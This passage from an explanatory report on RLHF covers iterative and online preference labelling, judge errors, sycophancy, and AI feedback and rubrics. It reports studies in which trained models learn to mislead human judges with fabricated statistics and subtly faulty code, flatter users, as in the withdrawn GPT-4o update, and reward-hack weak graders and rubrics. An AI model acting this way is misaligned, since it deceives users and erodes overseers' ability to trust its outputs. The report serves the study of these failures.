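Bai and colleagues repeatedly trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons on its outputs, and added them to the existing labels. They then trained new reward models on the combined data, and new policies against those reward models. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed dataset, but the comparison somewhat favoured it because it had about 20% more data and better training settings.

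Meta followed a similar weekly cycle for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Old labels remain useful because they help the reward model recognise bad answers that the policy might drift back towards.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much repeated rounds should help. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted true reward is

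R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20 again, one round gives a reward of about 5.0, while five rounds, each covering a distance of 4, give about 13.1. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add together. It also implies that enough rounds would produce unlimited gains, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula.

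*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect large savings. The model learns most from labels on the kinds of answer that the ideal policy would write. Suppose the starting model writes such answers once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), so almost every early label is on some other kind of answer. If training on the first batch makes such answers 20 times as common, the second batch will contain about 20 times as many useful comparisons for the same money.

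Kim and colleagues proved that this compounding can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With labels only on the starting model's outputs, that number grows as 1/ε² in the worst case, where ε is the remaining error in the policy's parameters. With fresh labels each round, it grows as log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many labels with the first method and twice as many with the second.

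The proof assumes a simplified class of policies, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and batches that are each large enough for the first update to point in the right direction. In experiments on language models, DPO with fresh comparisons outperformed DPO with fixed ones and kept improving from round to round.

Repeated rounds do not solve every problem that Shen and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues had already worried that RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, which would leave later rounds with more similar pairs to label. Fresh labels can stop the policy from exploiting an old mistake, but a judge's comparison of two nearly identical answers provides little information.

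### Choosing what to ask the judge

A developer can also choose which of the policy's answers to compare. Picking two at random often wastes the judge's time, but so can the obvious alternatives.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines a family of methods based on optimism, which favour answers whose value is uncertain. In its example, the learner has three possible answers and does not yet know that A is worth 1 while B and C are worth 0. It is unsure how B and C compare with A, so it samples both and asks the judge to compare them with each other. The result gives no information about A, so the learner remains just as unsure and asks for the same comparison again.

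They prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck like this for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio between the largest possible reward and the strength of the KL penalty. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which directly tests whether the latest change was an improvement. Their guarantees apply to a fixed list of options with no prompts, so for language models their proposal is a principle rather than a tested method.

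### Google DeepMind's algorithm

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined fresh labels with a careful choice of pairs. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned from demonstrations. Their algorithm repeats the following cycle.

1. The policy takes 64 prompts and writes 16 answers to each.
2. For every prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 possible pairs of answers and selects the one whose outcome it is most uncertain about.
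3. The judge chooses between the two answers in each selected pair.
4. The reward model adjusts to the 64 new labels straight away.
5. The policy adjusts too, using the updated reward model, and the next 64 prompts go to the new policy.

The fourth and fifth steps make this "online" learning. Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies after each round, which takes too much compute if the rounds are short. Asghari and colleagues instead make small updates to the existing models after every 64 labels, so the labels are always for responses from an almost current policy.

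For the policy's update, the reward model estimates the probability p that the judge would prefer one answer to another. The algorithm then changes the probability of the first answer in proportion to

p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.02 (both invented), the better answer gets a weight of +0.22. The worse answer gets 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.02 = −0.18.

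Without the nudge, the two weights would be +0.2 and −0.2. The difference is small, but online training without the nudge improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but also slowed progress. One plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of bad answers does not specify where that probability should go, and the nudge slightly favours keeping it on text that the policy already writes.

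The update also applies a KL penalty, measured from a running average of the policy's recent versions instead of from the starting model. This prevents sudden changes while letting the policy move far from the starting model over many batches. In each cycle, the policy also trains on 64 further prompts that no judge has labelled, using the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest.

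To measure uncertainty, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model. For each pair of answers, each network predicts the chance that the judge will choose the first. The networks start with different random values, so their predictions differ where the existing labels don't determine which answer the judge would choose. The algorithm sends the judge the pair for which the predictions vary most.

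Disagreement among the networks is different from an average prediction of 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they rate the two answers as equally good, and a label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is wrong. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

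But the networks cannot predict whether the judge will look carefully, so the algorithm may choose a pair whose difference the judge overlooks and learn almost nothing from the label.

The complete algorithm did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000 labels on the starting model's outputs. At GDPval's estimated $86 per judgement, that would cut labelling costs from $17.2 million to $1.7 million.

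The saving is probably less than tenfold compared with what developers already do. Asghari and colleagues also tested ordinary RLHF in rounds, with new models after every 25,600 labels, and online learning with randomly chosen pairs. Both did much better than using a fixed set of labels, so a developer that collects fresh labels every week already has some of the tenfold gain.

### How solid is the 1,000-fold projection?

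Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used in this way would match a billion labels used in ordinary RLHF. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the trained policy to the starting model:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger exponent b means the policy's remaining losses shrink faster as n grows.

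The paper does not give the exponents, but the projection implies their ratio. Let r be the new algorithm's exponent divided by that of ordinary RLHF, and assume that 20,000 labels with the new algorithm exactly match 200,000 with the old method. A million is 50 times 20,000, so by the fitted formula a million labels match

200,000 × 50^r

ordinary labels. Reaching a billion requires 50^r = 5,000, so r must be about 2.2. The table shows how much the answer depends on this ratio.

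| Ratio of exponents (r) | Ordinary labels matched by 1 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71 million | About 70-fold |
| 1.8 | 229 million | About 230-fold |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500-fold |
| 2.2 | 1.1 billion | About 1,100-fold |

An error of less than 20% in the ratio would cut the projected gain by more than three-quarters. An error that small is hard to rule out, because the experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. The projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF at least 5,000 times beyond the data.

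The extrapolated gain depends on the shape of the curve as much as on the exponents. Suppose that under both methods the true reward grew in proportion to √(log n), as in the formula from Aouad and colleagues, and that the new algorithm with 20,000 labels matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The gain at a million labels would then be only about 25-fold. That formula may not apply to the new algorithm, since its proof assumes that earlier answers don't affect the choice of the next pair. If ordinary RLHF instead stops improving, it could never match the new algorithm with any number of labels, and the ratio would have no finite value. The measured tenfold gain is much better evidence than any of these extrapolations.

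Even the tenfold gain comes from an experiment with a simulated judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be more complex than the policy could easily represent. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment leaves out inattention, fatigue and differences in values.

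The simulated judge also produced the final win rates. If the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its win rate would have gone up, and nothing in the experiment would have revealed the problem. An independent panel of people could check for this fairly cheaply, because they would only need to compare the finished policies.

Using people during training would be harder because they answer much more slowly than the simulated judge, which is almost instant. A million labels in batches of 64 make 15,625 batches, each of which has to wait for the one before. If a judgement takes five minutes, the training would need about 54 days of round-the-clock work. At two hours per judgement, it would need more than three and a half years, however many experts the developer hires. Even 20,000 two-hour labels would take 26 days. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but more of the labels would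 then concern an outdated policy.

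## What happens when the judges cannot tell which output is better?

Fresh labels and well-chosen pairs make each judgement more useful, but only if judges favour the better output more often than the worse one. If 101 people independently compare two answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Their errors are random, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, so they largely cancel out.

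Now suppose the worse answer reads more smoothly and has a flaw that is hard to spot, so each judge has only a 40% chance of picking the better one. The majority is now wrong about 98% of the time. With 11 judges it would be wrong about 75% of the time, and with 1,001 almost always. The error is systematic, pushing most judges the same way, so adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

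The reward model learns the judges' errors. If 60% of labels favour the flawed answer, Bradley-Terry training scores that answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 shrinks the typical sampling error in this gap from 0.20 to 0.02, but the flawed answer still scores higher. The discussion of Xing's model included an example of this, a medicine answer whose wrong dose few judges noticed.

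### From a missed flaw to a trained habit

In an invented example, a user asks whether people work harder at home. One answer explains that the evidence is mixed, and the other cites a made-up survey of 4,200 firms. Labellers with only a few minutes cannot look up every survey, and 60% of them choose the answer with the impressive figure.

The reward model then learns which features the winning answers share. It cannot learn that the surveys are fictitious, because the labels don't record this. Answers with precise statistics tend to win, so it scores them 0.41 higher.

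Finally, the policy optimises that score. Suppose it invented a statistic in 20% of its answers before RLHF. The exact solution given earlier implies that the optimal policy would do so in 36% of answers at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1. This can happen even though no labeller wanted fabricated evidence and the policy has no intention to deceive. Fresh labels would not help, since the new judges would miss the same flaw. In ordinary overoptimisation, by contrast, people would reject the bad outputs if they saw them.

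Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the last step. If a share p of the starting model's answers to a prompt has some feature, the ideal policy changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the feature, m₀ is the average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example at β = 0.5, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 0.16, the rise from 20% to 36%.

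The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows the feature, so a model that is confident about the facts has some protection. The averages m₁ and m₀ depend heavily on the highest scores, because the exponential gives those scores enormous weight. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct a user's false belief and all score 1. The other half endorse the belief and score 0, except for one in 100 that is so persuasive it scores 3. (These numbers are invented too.) Light training (β = 1) reduces endorsement from 50% to 30%, but after heavier training (β = 0.1), nearly every answer is one of the persuasive endorsements. Heavier training can therefore increase endorsement of a false belief even when the reward model favours the truth on average and light training reduces it.

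### An experiment on misled judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging its outputs. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, based on the APPS programming problems, it wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every one of about 34 tests.

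The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes and the full passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

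For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how their judges checked programs in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after RLHF |
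|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often in all three settings, although correctness hardly improved. They worked at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

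The last column matters most for the calculation at the start. Before RLHF, judges rejected wrong answers to questions more than half the time, so a majority vote would have tended to help. After RLHF, they rejected only 30–35% of them. If all wrong answers were equally hard to spot, adding judges would now make the verdict worse. On programming, judges still rejected 52% of wrong answers, just above the 50% needed for adding judges to help.

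The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more believable. In one case the model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

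### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question-answering half, the software cut each story so severely that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model did not see the story. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, nor could the reward model have rewarded it for doing so, and the policy could raise its score only by learning to sound right.

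They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer policy (Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2) that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer policy but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed close to that level, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

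Wen's team replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly truncates long inputs. They also argued that withholding the story imitates real supervision, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer.

That reply is partly convincing, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. A developer who found such a fault would normally fix it. The critique also has gaps. It covers one of the three settings, and nobody repeated the human study on the corrected model. In the programming setting, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues did not test how much this mattered.

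The human results therefore support a narrower claim than the title makes. When the reward contains no information about whether an answer is right, training can produce wrong answers that persuade people, even those who have the evidence but little time to read it. The rerun supports the claim that a reward with access to the evidence can train the policy to answer correctly. Which result applies to a task depends on how much of the evidence its judges can see.

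In the 45-second maths experiment that Leike describes, people's accuracy fell even though training rewarded correctness. When Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness, however, the model improved and misled judges far less often when it was wrong. Rewarding correctness therefore may or may not keep outputs easy to check.

### When judges like agreement

The best-studied surface feature is agreement with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement. Such a model may endorse a false claim, drop a correct answer when challenged, or praise poor work.

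*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported consistent sycophancy in several assistants trained with human feedback, and looked for a cause in Anthropic's public preference data. A statistical model predicted people's choices from 23 features of each pair of answers. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful one, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was mistaken.

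*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is accurate. The Meta team had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test items.

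The table's third column is calculated from the team's figures and excludes pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally. The last two columns show the percentage of all pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| Dataset | Judges | Choices for the more agreeable answer | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
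|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and RLHF trains models to provide it. But a reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

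Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is more worrying. A margin of 23.4 points means voters chose the more agreeable answer at least 62% of the time when the two differed, which is close to the 60% in the opening example. But those answers usually came from two different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality and a comparison label cannot separate the two. This is right about adding more labels of the same kind, but less convincing about all preference data, since preferences on invalid moral claims in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreeing with the user. That dataset was designed to study diverse values and included people from different countries.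 The three datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference mattered.

Agreement with the user is only one source of systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by the judges' state when they label. Labels also don't explain all sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

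### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

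OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier note, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

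A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, so it cannot reflect consequences that have not happened yet. For example, a user whom the model has just encouraged to quit a job in anger may be pleased with the conversation but regret the decision a month later.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release for a related reason. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those trials relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so they missed the same problem. The release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spent much longer with the model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

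The account is candid, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible, and no published experiment has retrained the model without the thumbs signal. It also concerns feedback from users, which Chandna and colleagues distinguish from standard RLHF. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, but standard RLHF uses hired annotators, who have instructions and no personal stake in the answer. The distinction is fair, although a hired annotator who approves of a pleasing answer gives it the same label as a user would.

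### Which limits are fundamental?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could reasonably address tractable problems by improving RLHF. Fundamental problems are so substantial that overcoming them would require a method that is no longer RLHF, although improvements can still reduce them.

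| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Choosing representative judges and getting good work from them; judges' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; simple mistakes; judges who see only part of the situation; biased data collection | People cannot judge difficult tasks well; people can be misled; quality costs more; richer feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Testing reward models is hard and expensive | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward cannot represent a diverse society; reward models can generalise badly even from correct labels; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
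| Policy | Unstable training; vulnerability to attacks; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Poor behaviour in new situations even after correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Each changes the data the other learns from; deciding how often to collect fresh labels | None listed |

Casper and colleagues describe the division between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and the problems involving judges show why. They class a judge's partial view as tractable because developers can show the judge everything the policy sees, but they note that a judge with too little time may effectively have a partial view even when all the information is available. The readers with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage were in that position. Whether their errors look tractable or fundamental depends on whether the developer can pay for an hour per answer.

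Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy both under judges' biases, which better selection and training could reduce, and under people's vulnerability to being misled, which they class as a fundamental limit. Some of the fundamental limits are not specific to RLHF. They say, for example, that the difficulty of representing a diverse society applies to AI alignment in general.

### How far better conditions move the boundary

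The evidence partly supports the objection that developers have hardly tried to help judges do better. Most of the failures above involved hurried judges, thin instructions or missing information, all of which can be improved.

Supplying missing information has the largest measured effect. It raised accuracy from the level of guessing to 72% in the rerun of the question-answering experiment. But the judge was a reward model, and the relevant facts were all in one story that fit into its input.

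More time also appears to help. QuALITY's official answers come from three to five people who read without a time limit, whereas judges given three minutes were wrong 41–43% of the time even before RLHF. This comparison somewhat overstates the untimed readers' accuracy, because their own agreement defines the right answer. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with no time limit.

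The results for tools are mixed. Wen's programmers could run the code, unlike the judges in Leike's bug-finding experiment, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs after RLHF. Rewarding the policy for passing easy tests had taught it to pass the sort of test that judges write. Thirty-four tests would have caught those programs, but training against 34 tests would reward a policy for exploiting whatever they leave out. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did worse. It had identified deliberately planted bugs almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's ordinary errors.

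Better instructions and a different choice of judges might explain why Community Alignment shows so little preference for unwarranted agreement, but no experiment in this group changed the instructions alone. Developers can also correct a bias directly, but only if somebody has already noticed it and can measure it. For example, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common.

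Better conditions can therefore help judges evaluate outputs correctly on many tasks where a careful person could find the flaw. None of this evidence shows that they help on tasks where a careful expert with time and tools would still miss it.

Developers can find out which kind of task they have by gathering outputs that experts with more time and better tools know to be wrong, then counting how many the ordinary judges accept. If the judges accept more than half, collecting more of the same labels will probably make the policy worse. This check requires someone who can establish the right answer during training, and nobody can do that for the flood-defence plan.

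## Can AI systems stretch a limited supply of human judgement?

A developer who doesn't have enough expert time can have a model do some of the judging. How much this helps depends on why judgement is scarce. A tax lawyer may need two hours to tell which of two tax plans is better, and a model that predicts the lawyer's verdicts would save that time. But if experts cannot tell which of two flood-defence plans is better, a model that predicts their verdicts only gives the same unreliable answers faster. In that case, the developer needs a method that leads to better verdicts than people reach alone.

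| Method | What people supply | What the AI multiplies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback from principles | A list of written principles | Choices between answers | Save time |
| AI labelling guided by people | A small set of carefully checked labels | Labels on many similar pairs | Save time |
| Rubrics with an AI grader | Criteria for each prompt, or a model answer | Scores for every rollout | Save time |
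| Scalable oversight | The final verdict | Critiques and arguments that inform it | Reach harder tasks |
| Generalisation | Judgements on easier tasks | Judgements on harder tasks | Reach harder tasks |

### AI feedback from written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels about harm with a list of principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next, it chose the better answer from each of many pairs according to a principle, and the developers trained a reward model on those choices and on human labels about helpfulness. Once people had written the principles, the model could apply them to any number of pairs.

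*RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared AI labels with human labels on summarisation. About 70% of the time, people preferred summaries from a model trained with either kind of label to those from a model trained only on demonstrations, and they liked the two methods about equally. Most people can judge a short summary, so this is evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on an easy task, but it is little evidence that they can do so on tasks people find hard to judge.

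Errors enter when the model applies the principles. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The policy learns to exploit the AI judge's biases, as it does with human judges. The paper's examples include favouring long answers, flattering answers, and answers that contain claims about their own high quality.

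General principles also leave out what matters in a particular case. "Give correct information" does not specify which dose of a medicine is correct. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on an AI judge's scores for a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise. This policy did worse than policies trained with criteria written for each prompt.

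AI feedback has since become routine. In July 2024, Leike listed constitutional AI among the usual ways developers train models. Models also write and label much of the preference data that developers share publicly, which raises the question of how good those labels are.

### A small human-checked set that guides a large one

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and more than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by models. In an early test, adding 12 million of these pairs to a reward model's training data without checking the labels did not improve the reward model.

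The team at Skywork AI then combined a little careful human labelling with a lot of AI labelling. Fewer than 20 annotators chose the better answer in each pair, using search engines and AI models to check facts and run code. A reward model trained on AI labels then predicted these choices. For each wrong prediction, the software picked eight similar unchecked pairs for AI models to label. It picked fewer when the prediction was right, such as four if the reward model had given the human choice a 60% chance and one if it had given it 90%. The AI labellers received up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled.

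Human labelling stopped after eight rounds. The reward models and AI labellers then sorted through the remaining tens of millions of pairs, bringing the checked collection to 26 million.

Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. Liu and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but at their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be nearer 100,000, or one for every 260 pairs in the final collection.

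Most of the improvement came from those few human labels. In a test of the first round, AI labelling without human guidance raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI labellers similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling alone.

The team also relabelled its human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

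| Who made the new labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The results in the last two rows are probably somewhat inflated. People had made the original labels with AI help, so a method that also combined people and AI was likely to agree with those labels. Still, the gap between AI models alone and people alone is notable, especially on subjective questions.

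The better reward model also produced better policies. A small Llama model trained against it scored 40.9 on average across four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained against an older and larger reward model. But AI judges also score those benchmarks, so the judges may share some of the reward model's preferences.

The method avoids the hardest cases, because annotators gave priority to pairs with a clear answer and discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues also describe pairs that were too specialised for their annotators, where AI models with search tools were the only practical judges. A specialist could presumably have judged those pairs at a higher price. The AI labellers therefore judged pairs that the hired annotators could not, but there is no sign that they could judge pairs too difficult for experts.

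### How far does one rubric go?

A rubric lets an expert explain what matters before the policy has written anything. For HealthBench, a medical test from 2025, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation, and an AI grader checks each answer against them.

Gunjal and colleagues used such criteria as a training reward. In the simplest version, the reward is

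Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9.

One question in the training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the correct dose scores 4.3 / 5.3 ≈ 0.81, while a fully correct answer scores 1. The grader therefore penalises an error that a hurried labeller might have missed. But a brief answer that gives the right dose and omits the formula and calculation scores only 0.68, which is lower than the score for the thorough answer with the wrong dose.

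In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The table compares this version with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI grader's overall score, with no criteria | 23.9% |
| An AI grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
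| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as those written by humans if it had a good answer to work from. Experts would then supply that answer instead of writing the criteria.

The HealthBench scores may be inflated, because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the policies both during training and in the main tests. A policy that had learned to write answers this grader scores highly would have done well in both, even if the answers were no better. But rubric training also beat training on the grader's overall score by up to 7% in relative terms on a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and learning the grader's preferences cannot easily explain that gain.

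Suppose an expert takes three hours to write a rubric, and an AI grader uses it to score 100,000 rollouts. (These figures are hypothetical, but three hours is plausible. One contractor's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, according to 凤凰网's feature.) Each rollout then uses about a tenth of a second of expert time. At $105 an hour, the rubric costs $315, or 0.3 cents per rollout. Judging every rollout directly, at two hours each, would take 200,000 hours and cost $21 million.

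Few rubrics score as many as 100,000 rollouts, because each one belongs to a single prompt. If the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt and goes through the prompts five times, a rubric scores 80 rollouts. Each rollout then takes 2.25 minutes of expert time, still about 50 times less than a two-hour judgement. Reaching 100,000 would take 1,250 such training runs, or a developer who reuses the rubric for many models. Writing rubrics for 12,500 prompts would take 37,500 hours and cost about $3.9 million. This helps explain why researchers so often have models write the rubrics.

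Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In training, a rubric works as a list of ways to earn reward, even if the expert who wrote it thinks of it as a description of a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways this goes wrong. The grader may give credit for criteria the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

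To measure the grader's mistakes, the researchers trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, as the grader. Three leading models from different companies checked the results but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that had just started to earn credit from the training grader all three models marked as unmet.

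With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Typical grading mistakes included giving full credit to an answer that did only half of what a criterion required or merely mentioned the right topic.

A better grader did not solve the second problem. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. Judges who had the rubrics favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel who did not have them favoured the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

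Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was on errors it should avoid or claims the grader had to verify. Listing every way an answer can be wrong, long-winded or off the point is much harder than listing five facts that belong in it. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

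A model wrote these rubrics, so expert-written ones might do better. But HealthBench's physicians also put 76% of the weight on what an answer should contain. Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit from adding criteria about pitfalls to their model-written rubrics, perhaps because writing good pitfall criteria requires foreseeing the policy's mistakes.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They ignored the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on many steps. Duplicate criteria weaken this effect, because if three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also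 tested a version that removes similar criteria as a group.

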